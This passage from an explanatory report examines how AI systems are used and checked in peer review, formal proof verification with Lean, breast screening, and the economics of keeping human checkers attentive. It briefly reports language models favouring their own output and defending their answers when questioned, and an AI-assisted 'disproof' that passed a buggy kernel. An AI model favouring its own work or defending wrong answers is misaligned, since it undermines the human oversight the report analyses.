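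*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers and interviewed nine. Their main complaint was that the system's requests for more specific reviews were themselves vague. Several called the comments generic, and one said that a system telling him to add detail should tell him how. Another disliked being second-guessed after he had finished and said, "It's like a critic". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to gain from general advice about writing a report.

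Requiring specific feedback can also exclude useful comments. The system could point out a reviewer's misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. The designers wanted to prevent invented errors, but the rule also meant that the system made few comments of this kind, which may have been the most valuable it could offer. No one randomly assigned reviewers to general or specific feedback, so the case for specificity rests on these complaints and on the fact that nobody can check an objection without knowing what it is about.

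### An official review without a vote

The organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) went further and gave every paper that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system received only the paper, worked in several stages, and could run code and search the web. It produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under a dollar each. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* specified that the AI review would contain no score or recommendation and would replace no human reviewer, and that people would make every decision.

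*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey with 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated statements about a human or AI review on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. AI reviews scored higher on six of the nine criteria, and human reviews scored higher on three. The table gives the difference in average rating for eight of the criteria.

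| Criterion | Which reviews did better | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors of their own | Human | 0.22 |
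| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Different mixes of people judged the two kinds of review. Reviewers supplied 65% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. An author may resent a human reviewer who has just recommended rejection. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members, so the difference in mix may have exaggerated it. Participation was also voluntary.

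Even so, the results are what one would expect from a useful critic that would make a poor judge. The system raised more good points than the human reviewers but also more bad ones, and it was worse at telling which points mattered. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers with errors inserted by a language model. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of the errors about the paper's significance. They did not measure how often it raised false alarms in this test.

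Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The main argument for giving a critic some power is that people can easily ignore one without a vote, even when it is right. The argument against is that people can tolerate a critic's mistakes only while they can dismiss them. If each objection automatically lowered a paper's score, every false objection would hurt the paper's authors.

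AAAI's rules did not fully protect authors from mistaken objections in AI reviews. Senior committee members could read the AI review when they decided which papers would reach the second phase, but authors could reply only if their papers got that far.

### Whether decisions improved

None of these programmes shows that conferences chose better papers. At AAAI-26 every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. At ICML the feedback stopped before the review process began, and the organisers measured authors' opinions of it. The ICLR trial had a control group, but the acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one report selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's summary for the conference, calls this result consistent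 with the aim of improving discussion without arguing for or against any paper.

We can learn little about accuracy from an unchanged acceptance rate. Two committees that each accept 31 papers out of 100 have the same rate even if they choose entirely different papers. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to know which papers deserved acceptance, and reviewers often disagree about that. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random.

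A better trial would give an AI review to a random selection of papers, then count the serious errors that independent experts later found in the accepted papers with and without one. NeurIPS has designed a 2026 experiment that also uses random assignment, but of reviewers rather than papers. Reviewers work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with a model that gives structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh each paper's reviews, then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. This should show whether AI help leads to reviews that area chairs consider better, though they may prefer a persuasive review to a correct one.

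### When the reviewer's aid writes the review

In all three programmes, the organisers decided what the AI system would do and told the people involved. Many reviewers have privately decided for themselves how to use AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analysed the public reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but a fully generated review could breach its code of ethics.

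Pangram sells the detection software, so it has an interest in the result, but its figure is the best available. When Emi ran the detector on reviews for ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, it never labelled one as fully generated. That test supports the detector's ability to distinguish human from machine text, but it cannot show how well the detector separates fully generated text from a reviewer's own notes that a model has written up, because the older reviews contained neither. In 2026, NeurIPS warned that a score of 100% on a different Pangram measure indicates substantive AI use in many parts of a text, not that AI wrote all of it.

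It is harder to establish whether reviewers handed over their judgement along with the writing. Emi argues that they did, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to express their own opinions, the average score should have stayed the same. But reviewers who rely on AI may be more hurried or more lenient than others to begin with. In a study of ICLR 2024 that Wang and colleagues summarise, AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same paper. Receiving an AI-assisted review was associated with a 3.1-point rise in the chance of acceptance, and a 4.9-point rise for borderline papers. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers.

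A reviewer who submits generated text as her own lets the AI system score the paper and makes its opinion look human, neither of which AAAI had allowed. An area chair who reads three reviews may believe that three people have judged the paper when only two have. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues warn that reviewers may hide their use of AI and defend its mistakes when authors reply, to protect their professional authority. An objection is much less useful if the reviewer has a reason to defend it even when it is wrong.

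ICLR responded by holding reviewers responsible for whatever they post. It required them to disclose AI use and said it would use detectors only to flag reviews for area chairs to check. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. These penalties should discourage careless copying, but area chairs are less likely to catch a fluent, accurate review that contains no human judgement, since they may find nothing wrong with it.

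### Is a second model an independent critic?

An author who asks a model to criticise a draft from the same model is relying on it to notice what it has just missed. The model may also be biased towards its own work. Emi mentions an earlier study in which language models acting as judges often preferred their own output to human writing. A critic with this bias is too easy on its own drafts. It can also do active harm by persuading someone to replace a good human draft with a worse one. Recent models' work can still fall short of what an employer expects: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. (Models may also defend their own answers when a person questions them.)

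Emi found that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI-generated text received lower review scores, even though many of the reviews were also AI-generated. This doesn't show whether models favour their own writing, because those papers may have been worse and people wrote many of the reviews.

Using a different model is the obvious remedy, and several measurements from 2026 indicate how much independence it buys. They come from research on language models as judges, which mark answers as right or wrong or choose the better of two. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), the panel is worth this many independent judges:

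effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation (ρ) among nine models was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5.

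Models from different developers are less alike, but not by as much as one might hope. For *SynthAVE* (2026), researchers used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. To see what this could mean for criticism, suppose that each of two critics misses 30% of the serious flaws in a draft. The share that both miss is

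0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

Two fully independent critics would miss 9% of flaws. Two models from different families miss about 16%, and two from the same family about 20%. A second model is therefore well worth consulting, particularly one from another family, but an author who treats the two as independent will underestimate the remaining flaws by about half.

This calculation uses correlations between judges' verdicts. Correlations between critics' objections may differ, because two critics can dislike a paper for unrelated reasons. The study of *Nature*-family papers measured objections directly and also found much repetition among AI reviewers, who overlapped with one another far more than human reviewers did. The AI reviewers also raised a distinct 26% of issues that no human reviewer had raised. An AI critic is thus likely to add more to a human review than to another AI review, and a human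 critic should add more to an AI review than to another human review.

Independence also depends on what the critic has seen. In the diagnosis trial, the AI system's lists matched the doctors' more often when it had read theirs first, so an author who wants fresh objections should send the draft without saying what she thinks its weaknesses are. Two models given the same bridge report will also both lack any fact it omits. If nobody has recorded the thickness of the rusted steel, either model may list the measurement as missing, but a colleague can go to the bridge and measure it with a gauge.

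## The verifier and why checking is hard to sustain

Measuring the rusted steel would settle the critic's objection. Other standards that a verifier can use settle more than that, or much less.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so its approval covers every case the theorem covers. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and can't show what happens on the rest. A pathologist examining a biopsy settles whether that tissue sample is cancerous, but not whether there is a tumour elsewhere. A second reader, such as another radiologist looking at the same scan, is the weakest of these checks, since two readers can miss the same thing. Hospitals use second readers because they can't take a biopsy from every woman who comes for breast screening.

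### When checking is cheaper than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, in the engineer's load calculation, deciding how to model the beam takes training and thought, but reworking PL/4 takes a minute. In such cases it makes sense to let an unreliable generator produce many candidates, because a quick and dependable check will remove the bad ones.

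A long report with no answer key is harder to check. Suppose an AI system writes a report on 30 bridges that contains 200 factual claims. If the engineer needs six minutes to trace each claim to a measurement or a drawing, she will spend 20 hours, which may be longer than she would have taken to write the report herself. Even then, checking those claims won't show her whether the report omitted a 31st bridge.

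Partial checking saves effort by leaving out the checks that would find the most hidden errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) assume that early checks catch the obvious mistakes and that deeper checks, such as recomputing a result independently or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. Fluent AI-written text probably makes this problem worse, because it contains few of the clumsy sentences and misspelt names that used to be signs of careless work.

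### How Lean checks a proof

Checking takes less effort and is stricter in mathematics than in any other field. A formal proof is one that has been checked, almost always by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing such proofs. An author writes the statement of a theorem and then its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

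To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that their sum is 2(a + b). If the author writes 2(a + b + 1) by mistake, Lean's kernel rejects the step, whether the author is a professor or a language model and however persuasive the surrounding text is. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including any such gap.

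Writing formal proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Taylor (2026) gives instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

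Checking a proof remains much faster than writing one. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, and one of the newer kernels can check all of it in about 100 seconds (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Kernels are software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a kernel bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof also passed an out-of-date version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. That is a fair objection based on the record so far, but a false proof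 must still get past every checker, and two of the checkers that now come with Lean have much stronger guarantees. One has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, and the other is a translation of the first into a different programming language. Breitner (2026), who created the first, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

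### What Lean leaves to people

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

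People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would make no claim about any number, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

A competent reader can check a two-line statement quickly, but some statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The kernel has checked the proof, but a person still has to read the definitions line by line, without an answer key.

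A sensible division is for a person to write the statement, an AI system to prove it, and a proof-checking kernel to verify the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends something close to this for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it puts in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A program then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, under the same definitions, and can check the proof with several kernels.

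The same limit applies to premises about the physical world. Lean could confirm that a beam with a resistance of 450 kilonewton-metres cannot carry a bending moment of 500, but it could not confirm that the beam's resistance is 450.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts offered solutions or progress on 372. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two relied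 on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn ones did. This provides almost no statistical evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals go back to one error, and a single error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of falling among the manuscripts without code. A better reason for confidence in the manuscripts with code is that the kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so no proof that depended on that step could have passed.

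However, Lean code guarantees only the theorems it states. For about 38 of the 290 theorems in the release that had code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Although OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

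A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the result, which proved the theorem but left the error in the written proof.

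Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and the formal theorem would hold even if it were. But mathematicians learn new methods from the written proof, so someone still has to referee it.

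Lean cannot show whether a result matters, either. Its kernel checks a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When OpenAI released an earlier set of results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it asked mathematicians to "place them in context". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising the company called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". Judging 372 results takes experts who know what researchers in each field have been trying to do, and those experts' time is no less scarce than before.

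### One reader or two in breast screening

Medicine has no proof checker, so a Swedish trial of breast screening gives a better idea of how verification works in most fields. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers and colleagues compared this practice with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 randomly assigned women. In the AI group, a system first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who decided which women to call back for further tests.

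Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, or about 1.1 per scan instead of two. Each scan still had at least one human reader, so the AI system mostly replaced the second reader and decided which scans should keep one.

To count the cancers that screening missed, the researchers had to wait. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a cancer when a radiologist has seen something suspicious, but doctors don't take biopsies from women whose scans look clear. A missed cancer usually comes to light only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. The trial therefore measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found:

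sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers found between screenings)

| Group | Found at screening | Found between screenings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
| Two radiologists, no AI | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms. This is strong evidence that, in this programme, one radiologist with AI support can replace two radiologists for most scans without finding fewer cancers.

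The AI group had 12% fewer cancers found between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. The counts also show why higher sensitivity is not quite the same as fewer missed cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms in the two years between screenings, the drop would have been much larger. Many of them would probably have either come to light later, in which case finding them early may have saved lives, or never caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to tell these apart.

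The risk scores, the marks on the scans and the smaller number of readers were all introduced together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It does show that people can keep checking when there is rarely anything to find. Fewer than one woman in 100 in the AI group had a cancer found at screening or before the next screening, and the radiologists still found most of those cancers. But they were specialists whose whole job was to look for cancer, and most people who check AI output have other work to do.

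### Why better AI can make checking dearer

For such people, a more accurate system is a reason to check less. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. The same decline in effort may explain why people accept an AI system's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles, and why users individually approve fewer of an agent's actions over time.

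An employer might try to prevent this by paying for results. Suppose that checking one item costs the checker 10 in time and effort, and catches 80% of the AI system's errors. The employer can't see whether she has really checked, so it pays her a bonus for each error she catches. If a share p of the items contain an error, checking one item earns her the bonus with probability 0.8p. She will find it worthwhile only if

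bonus ≥ 10 / (0.8 × p)

The minimum bonus is 125 when the AI system gets 10% of items wrong, 1,250 at 1% and 12,500 at 0.1%. The verifier collects the bonus less often as errors become rarer, so the employer's average payment per item stays the same. At an error rate of 0.1%, she catches one error in every 1,250 items, which works out to 10 per item. But the employer pays more for each error caught. At that rate, the employer is right to stop checking if an undetected error would cost it less than 12,500.

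A bonus for each catch has practical problems too. Someone has to confirm that the original was wrong and the correction right, and a checker who goes months without a bonus may be tempted to report errors that aren't there. Employers more often reward correct work, whether or not the checker had to fix it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this kind of incentive in 2025 and found that the cost of keeping a checker attentive rises steeply as the AI system improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

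In their model, unlike the simple one, the employer pays a reward for every correct item. The checker gets it for nearly all items even if she does nothing, because the AI system is usually right. Checking still raises her chance of being paid by only 0.8p, so the reward must be as large as the bonus in the simple model, but the employer pays it for almost every item.

| AI error rate | Minimum bonus or reward | Average pay per item, bonus for each catch | Average pay per item, reward for each correct item |
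|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 10 | 122.5 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 10 | 1,247.5 |
| 0.1% | 12,500 | 10 | 12,497.5 |

This can make a less accurate AI system the better purchase. Suppose an undetected error costs the employer 100,000. With a system that errs on 2.5% of items, the employer pays the checker about 498 per item and loses an average of 500 to errors she misses, about 998 in total. With a system that errs on 1.2%, paying for checks brings the total to about 1,279, so the employer would do better to skip them and accept average losses of 1,200. The employer is therefore worse off with the more accurate system, with or without checks. If the employer could see whether the checker had done the work, it could pay her 10 per item, and the more accurate system would cost 250 in total.

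The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists the same choices for real firms in a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. Firms can delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result, which they treat as a special case. They showed that a reward proportional to the number of correct items must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect batch, might cost less, but if pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay required still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

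These proofs assume that the employer can't observe effort and can't pay less than nothing. Without the second assumption, an employer facing an error rate of 1% could offer 12.5 per item and charge the checker 1,250 for each error that got through. The checker would pay an average of 2.5 per item in penalties if she checked and 12.5 if she didn't, so checking would save her 10, exactly what it costs her. Few employees would accept a penalty equal to the pay for 100 items, but an engineer who could lose her licence over a collapsed bridge faces something similar. Such a threat works only if someone discovers the error and can trace it to her.

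Checkers may also care about getting the answer right. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker herself gains from success and loses from failure, but she may still stop checking because a check is worth less as the AI system's error rate falls. They also found that behaviour can change abruptly. A worker who is slightly better at detecting errors than a colleague may hand every task to the AI system while the colleague does every task by hand. An employer who watched only for a gradual decline could miss the change.

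### Planted errors, audits and selected cases

Random audits reduce the number of items the employer has to examine, but they don't fix the checker's incentive. In a random audit, the employer examines some of the finished items and pays according to what it finds. If it examines one item in ten, the reward for a correct one has to be ten times as large, so the average pay stays the same. Yin and colleagues include such audits in their proof of failure.

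An audit of the work itself is more promising, because it removes the assumption that nobody can observe effort. The council could ask the engineer to record the thickness she measured at each point and her own value for the bending moment, and pay her for the time this takes. She could still copy the system's figures into the form, as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them. But if the form asks for a measurement that was never given to the system, she can't copy it, and she would risk being caught if she made it up, because an auditor can go to the bridge and repeat the measurement.

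Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the AI system's outputs and pay the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of items contain a planted error and she catches 80% of them, the necessary bonus is 10 / (0.8 × 0.05) = 250. This doesn't depend on the system's own error rate, so the bonus stays at 250 and the average cost stays at 10 per item however good the system becomes. Since she can't tell which items contain a planted error, she has to check them all, and will catch real errors too.

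Planting errors works only if the verifier can't tell them from real ones. If the planted errors are cruder, she can learn to skim for them and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but because someone noticed them, they give little practice in finding the kind that nobody has caught. The employer also has to know the right answer to each planted item and make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. This is easy with image labels and much harder with a bridge report, where one altered figure may affect every page that follows.

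The remaining option is to check fewer, well-chosen items. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items contain errors, and a warning signal flags 100 items, including 8 of those 10. Checking only the flagged items costs 1,000 instead of 10,000 and catches 6.4 errors on average instead of 8. Because 8% of the flagged items contain errors, the minimum bonus falls from 1,250 to about 156. This is why the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

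Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a form of this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. They argued that a rational person follows the advice even when she could do better herself, if the improvement isn't worth the effort. If a correct answer earns 6 pence and the effort of working it out feels like losing 1 penny, she should accept advice that is right 60% of the time even if she would be right 75% of the time, because the extra 15 percentage points are worth only 0.9 pence.

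One group received 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. The others received 3 pence, plus a bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The second group's bonus was 3 pence on every image. The third group's was 6 pence, but only on images where the AI system's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for everyone. The selective bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The flat bonus led people to put the bonus ahead of accuracy, since it rewarded working alone even on images where the system was better than they were.

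The sums were small and the task was short. Participants also chose between accepting advice and working alone, which is simpler than looking for a fault in a finished document. The experiment is still useful evidence that it matters where an employer directs effort, as well as how much effort it pays for.

When the AI system's own confidence determines which items people check, they look least at the errors it is most confident about. The Swedish screening programme guarded against this by having a radiologist read even the low-risk scans. An employer who can't afford that could check a random sample of the unflagged items to find out what the signal misses. In the example above, though, the 900 unflagged items contain only two errors, and a sample of 90 would miss both about four times out of five. The employer would have to combine samples from many batches to learn whether it could trust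 the signal.

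## When an AI system's word should replace one's own judgement

Someone who can't check an answer has to decide how much to rely on its source. She can treat the answer as one piece of evidence and weigh it against her own reasons, or she can set those reasons aside and accept the answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about which she should do when the source is a human expert, and some now ask the same question about AI systems.

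### What makes a source an epistemic authority

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, surveys the definitions in use. Under the fullest one, a source A is an epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to a goal G, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S achieve G in D, and if A has this ability because A is in a substantially better position than S to know about D.

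In the bridge example, the specialist in corroded steel is an authority for the engineer if she rightly believes that he can and will help her find out how strong the beams are because he knows far more about rust than she does. A charlatan who impresses her doesn't qualify, and neither does a brilliant specialist she has never heard of. The gap in knowledge also has to be large. In Jäger's example, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The definition includes a time because a source can become less reliable, and a goal because a source may be good at supplying correct answers but poor at helping anyone understand them.

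Unlike authority, expertise doesn't depend on who is asking. On the best-known account, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and a substantial number of true beliefs in total. A grandmother who knows roughly how fish breathe is an authority for her grandchild without being an expert. Two equally good corrosion specialists are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other.

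Official authority is different again, though people often receive it because of what they know. A town gives its fire chief the power to order people out of a building because she understands fires. If her knowledge goes out of date, she keeps the power until someone removes her.

### Can a system without beliefs qualify?

Some definitions of epistemic authority exclude AI systems. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts belief-based accounts, which require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, with functional accounts, which require only a reliable and superior position. Lange sides with the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who defends a functional account. Some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, and Lange takes this as a reason to reject the belief-based definitions.

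That argument is too quick, because people can treat something as an authority when it isn't one. The functional account may also be too broad. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition covers any sufficiently strong indicator of the truth, which would make tree rings an authority on the age of trees. Jäger's definition might exclude them, because it requires an ability to help a particular person with her own questions. Unlike tree rings, a language model can answer many questions about trees and word its answers for whoever asks. But "prepared to help" is hard to apply to a system that may have no intentions.

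In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) take a middle position, arguing that AI systems cannot be experts and can hold only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) allows that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, but adds that authority between people is stronger because it also involves trust.

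We can decide when to defer without settling the definition. Bell proposes treating an AI system like a human witness whenever the differences between them don't affect the question at hand. A human source is worth following mainly because of its track record, freedom from bias and agreement with other good sources, all of which have counterparts in AI systems. A system's lack of beliefs doesn't make its answers any less likely to be right.

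One argument for full deference to an AI system is weaker if the system has no intentions. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that a person who tells us something invites our trust, and that accepting the invitation means lowering our guard and no longer relying on our own reasons. A system without intentions can't invite trust in this sense, so the case for letting its word replace one's own judgement has to rest on how often it is right.

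### The track-record argument

Pre-emption is the view that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons. In Zagzebski's formulation, the fact that an authority believes something gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it. On the rival total-evidence view, the authority's word is strong evidence to combine with those other reasons.

Zagzebski's main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who devised it for practical decisions. It has three premises and a conclusion:

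1. The authority answers questions of this kind correctly more often than I do.
2. If I adopt its answer every time, I will make mistakes exactly as often as it does.
3. If I sometimes keep my own answer when we disagree, I will make mistakes in those cases at my own, higher rate.
4. So I will be right most often if I let its answer replace mine every time.

The argument depends on the claim about exceptions, since nobody disputes that copying a source gives you its error rate. An example shows when that claim holds. Suppose an AI system and the engineer separately judge whether each of many bridges can stay open. The system is right 95% of the time and she is right 70%. If their errors are independent, the bridges divide as follows.

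| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system right** | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| **AI system wrong** | 3.5% | 1.5% |

She and the system disagree about 32% of the bridges, and the system is right about 28.5 / 32, or 89%, of those. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. She should therefore always choose the system's answer and use her own view only to judge how confident to be in it.

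If she overrules the system in a fifth of their disagreements, chosen on a hunch, she corrects 0.7% of all the answers and makes 5.7% wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. This result does not depend on their errors being independent. Even if she were right about every bridge the system got wrong, the pattern most favourable to her, the system would still be right in 86% of their disagreements.

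She needs a way to pick out the exceptions. If the two answers are equally likely to begin with and the system is equally reliable on both, its answer favours one side by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. To justify overruling it, her combined evidence must favour the other answer by more than 19 to 1. Her ordinary judgement counts for only 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, so she would need further, independent evidence favouring her answer by more than about 8 to 1. A hunch is too weak, but a measurement showing that half the steel has gone might be enough if the system has seen only the old drawings.

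The threshold depends heavily on the system's accuracy. It is 4 to 1 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 99 to 1 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Suppose she has strong evidence of her own about one bridge in ten, and is right about 99% of those bridges. If she follows her own judgement on those bridges and the system's on the rest, overall accuracy rises to 95.4%. This is a counterexample to the claim about exceptions, but the gain is small and she can easily lose it. If she is right about only 80% of the bridges she feels sure about, the same policy lowers accuracy to 93.5%.

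People often feel sure when they are wrong. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, yet in studies about 85% of people keep their first choice. Many would confidently overrule a mathematician who told them to switch.

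### Whether the arithmetic supports replacement

So far, the example supports nearly always choosing the system's answer, but not discarding one's own view. An engineer who ignored her own judgement would be 95% confident in the system's answer for every bridge, when she ought to be 98% confident where she agrees with it and 89% confident where she disagrees. She also needs her own view to find the bridges on which they disagree. These make up 32% of the bridges but contain 70% of the system's errors, so she should choose them if the council can afford to send a specialist to only some of the bridges.

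Grundmann replies that an expert has usually considered all the evidence a layperson has, and is better at weighing it. If the layperson then adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she counts the same evidence twice, and any change she makes to the verdict probably makes it worse. In the bridge case, the engineer and the system may have worked from the same drawings. Their errors would then be less independent than assumed in the table, and her agreement would be weaker evidence that the system is right.

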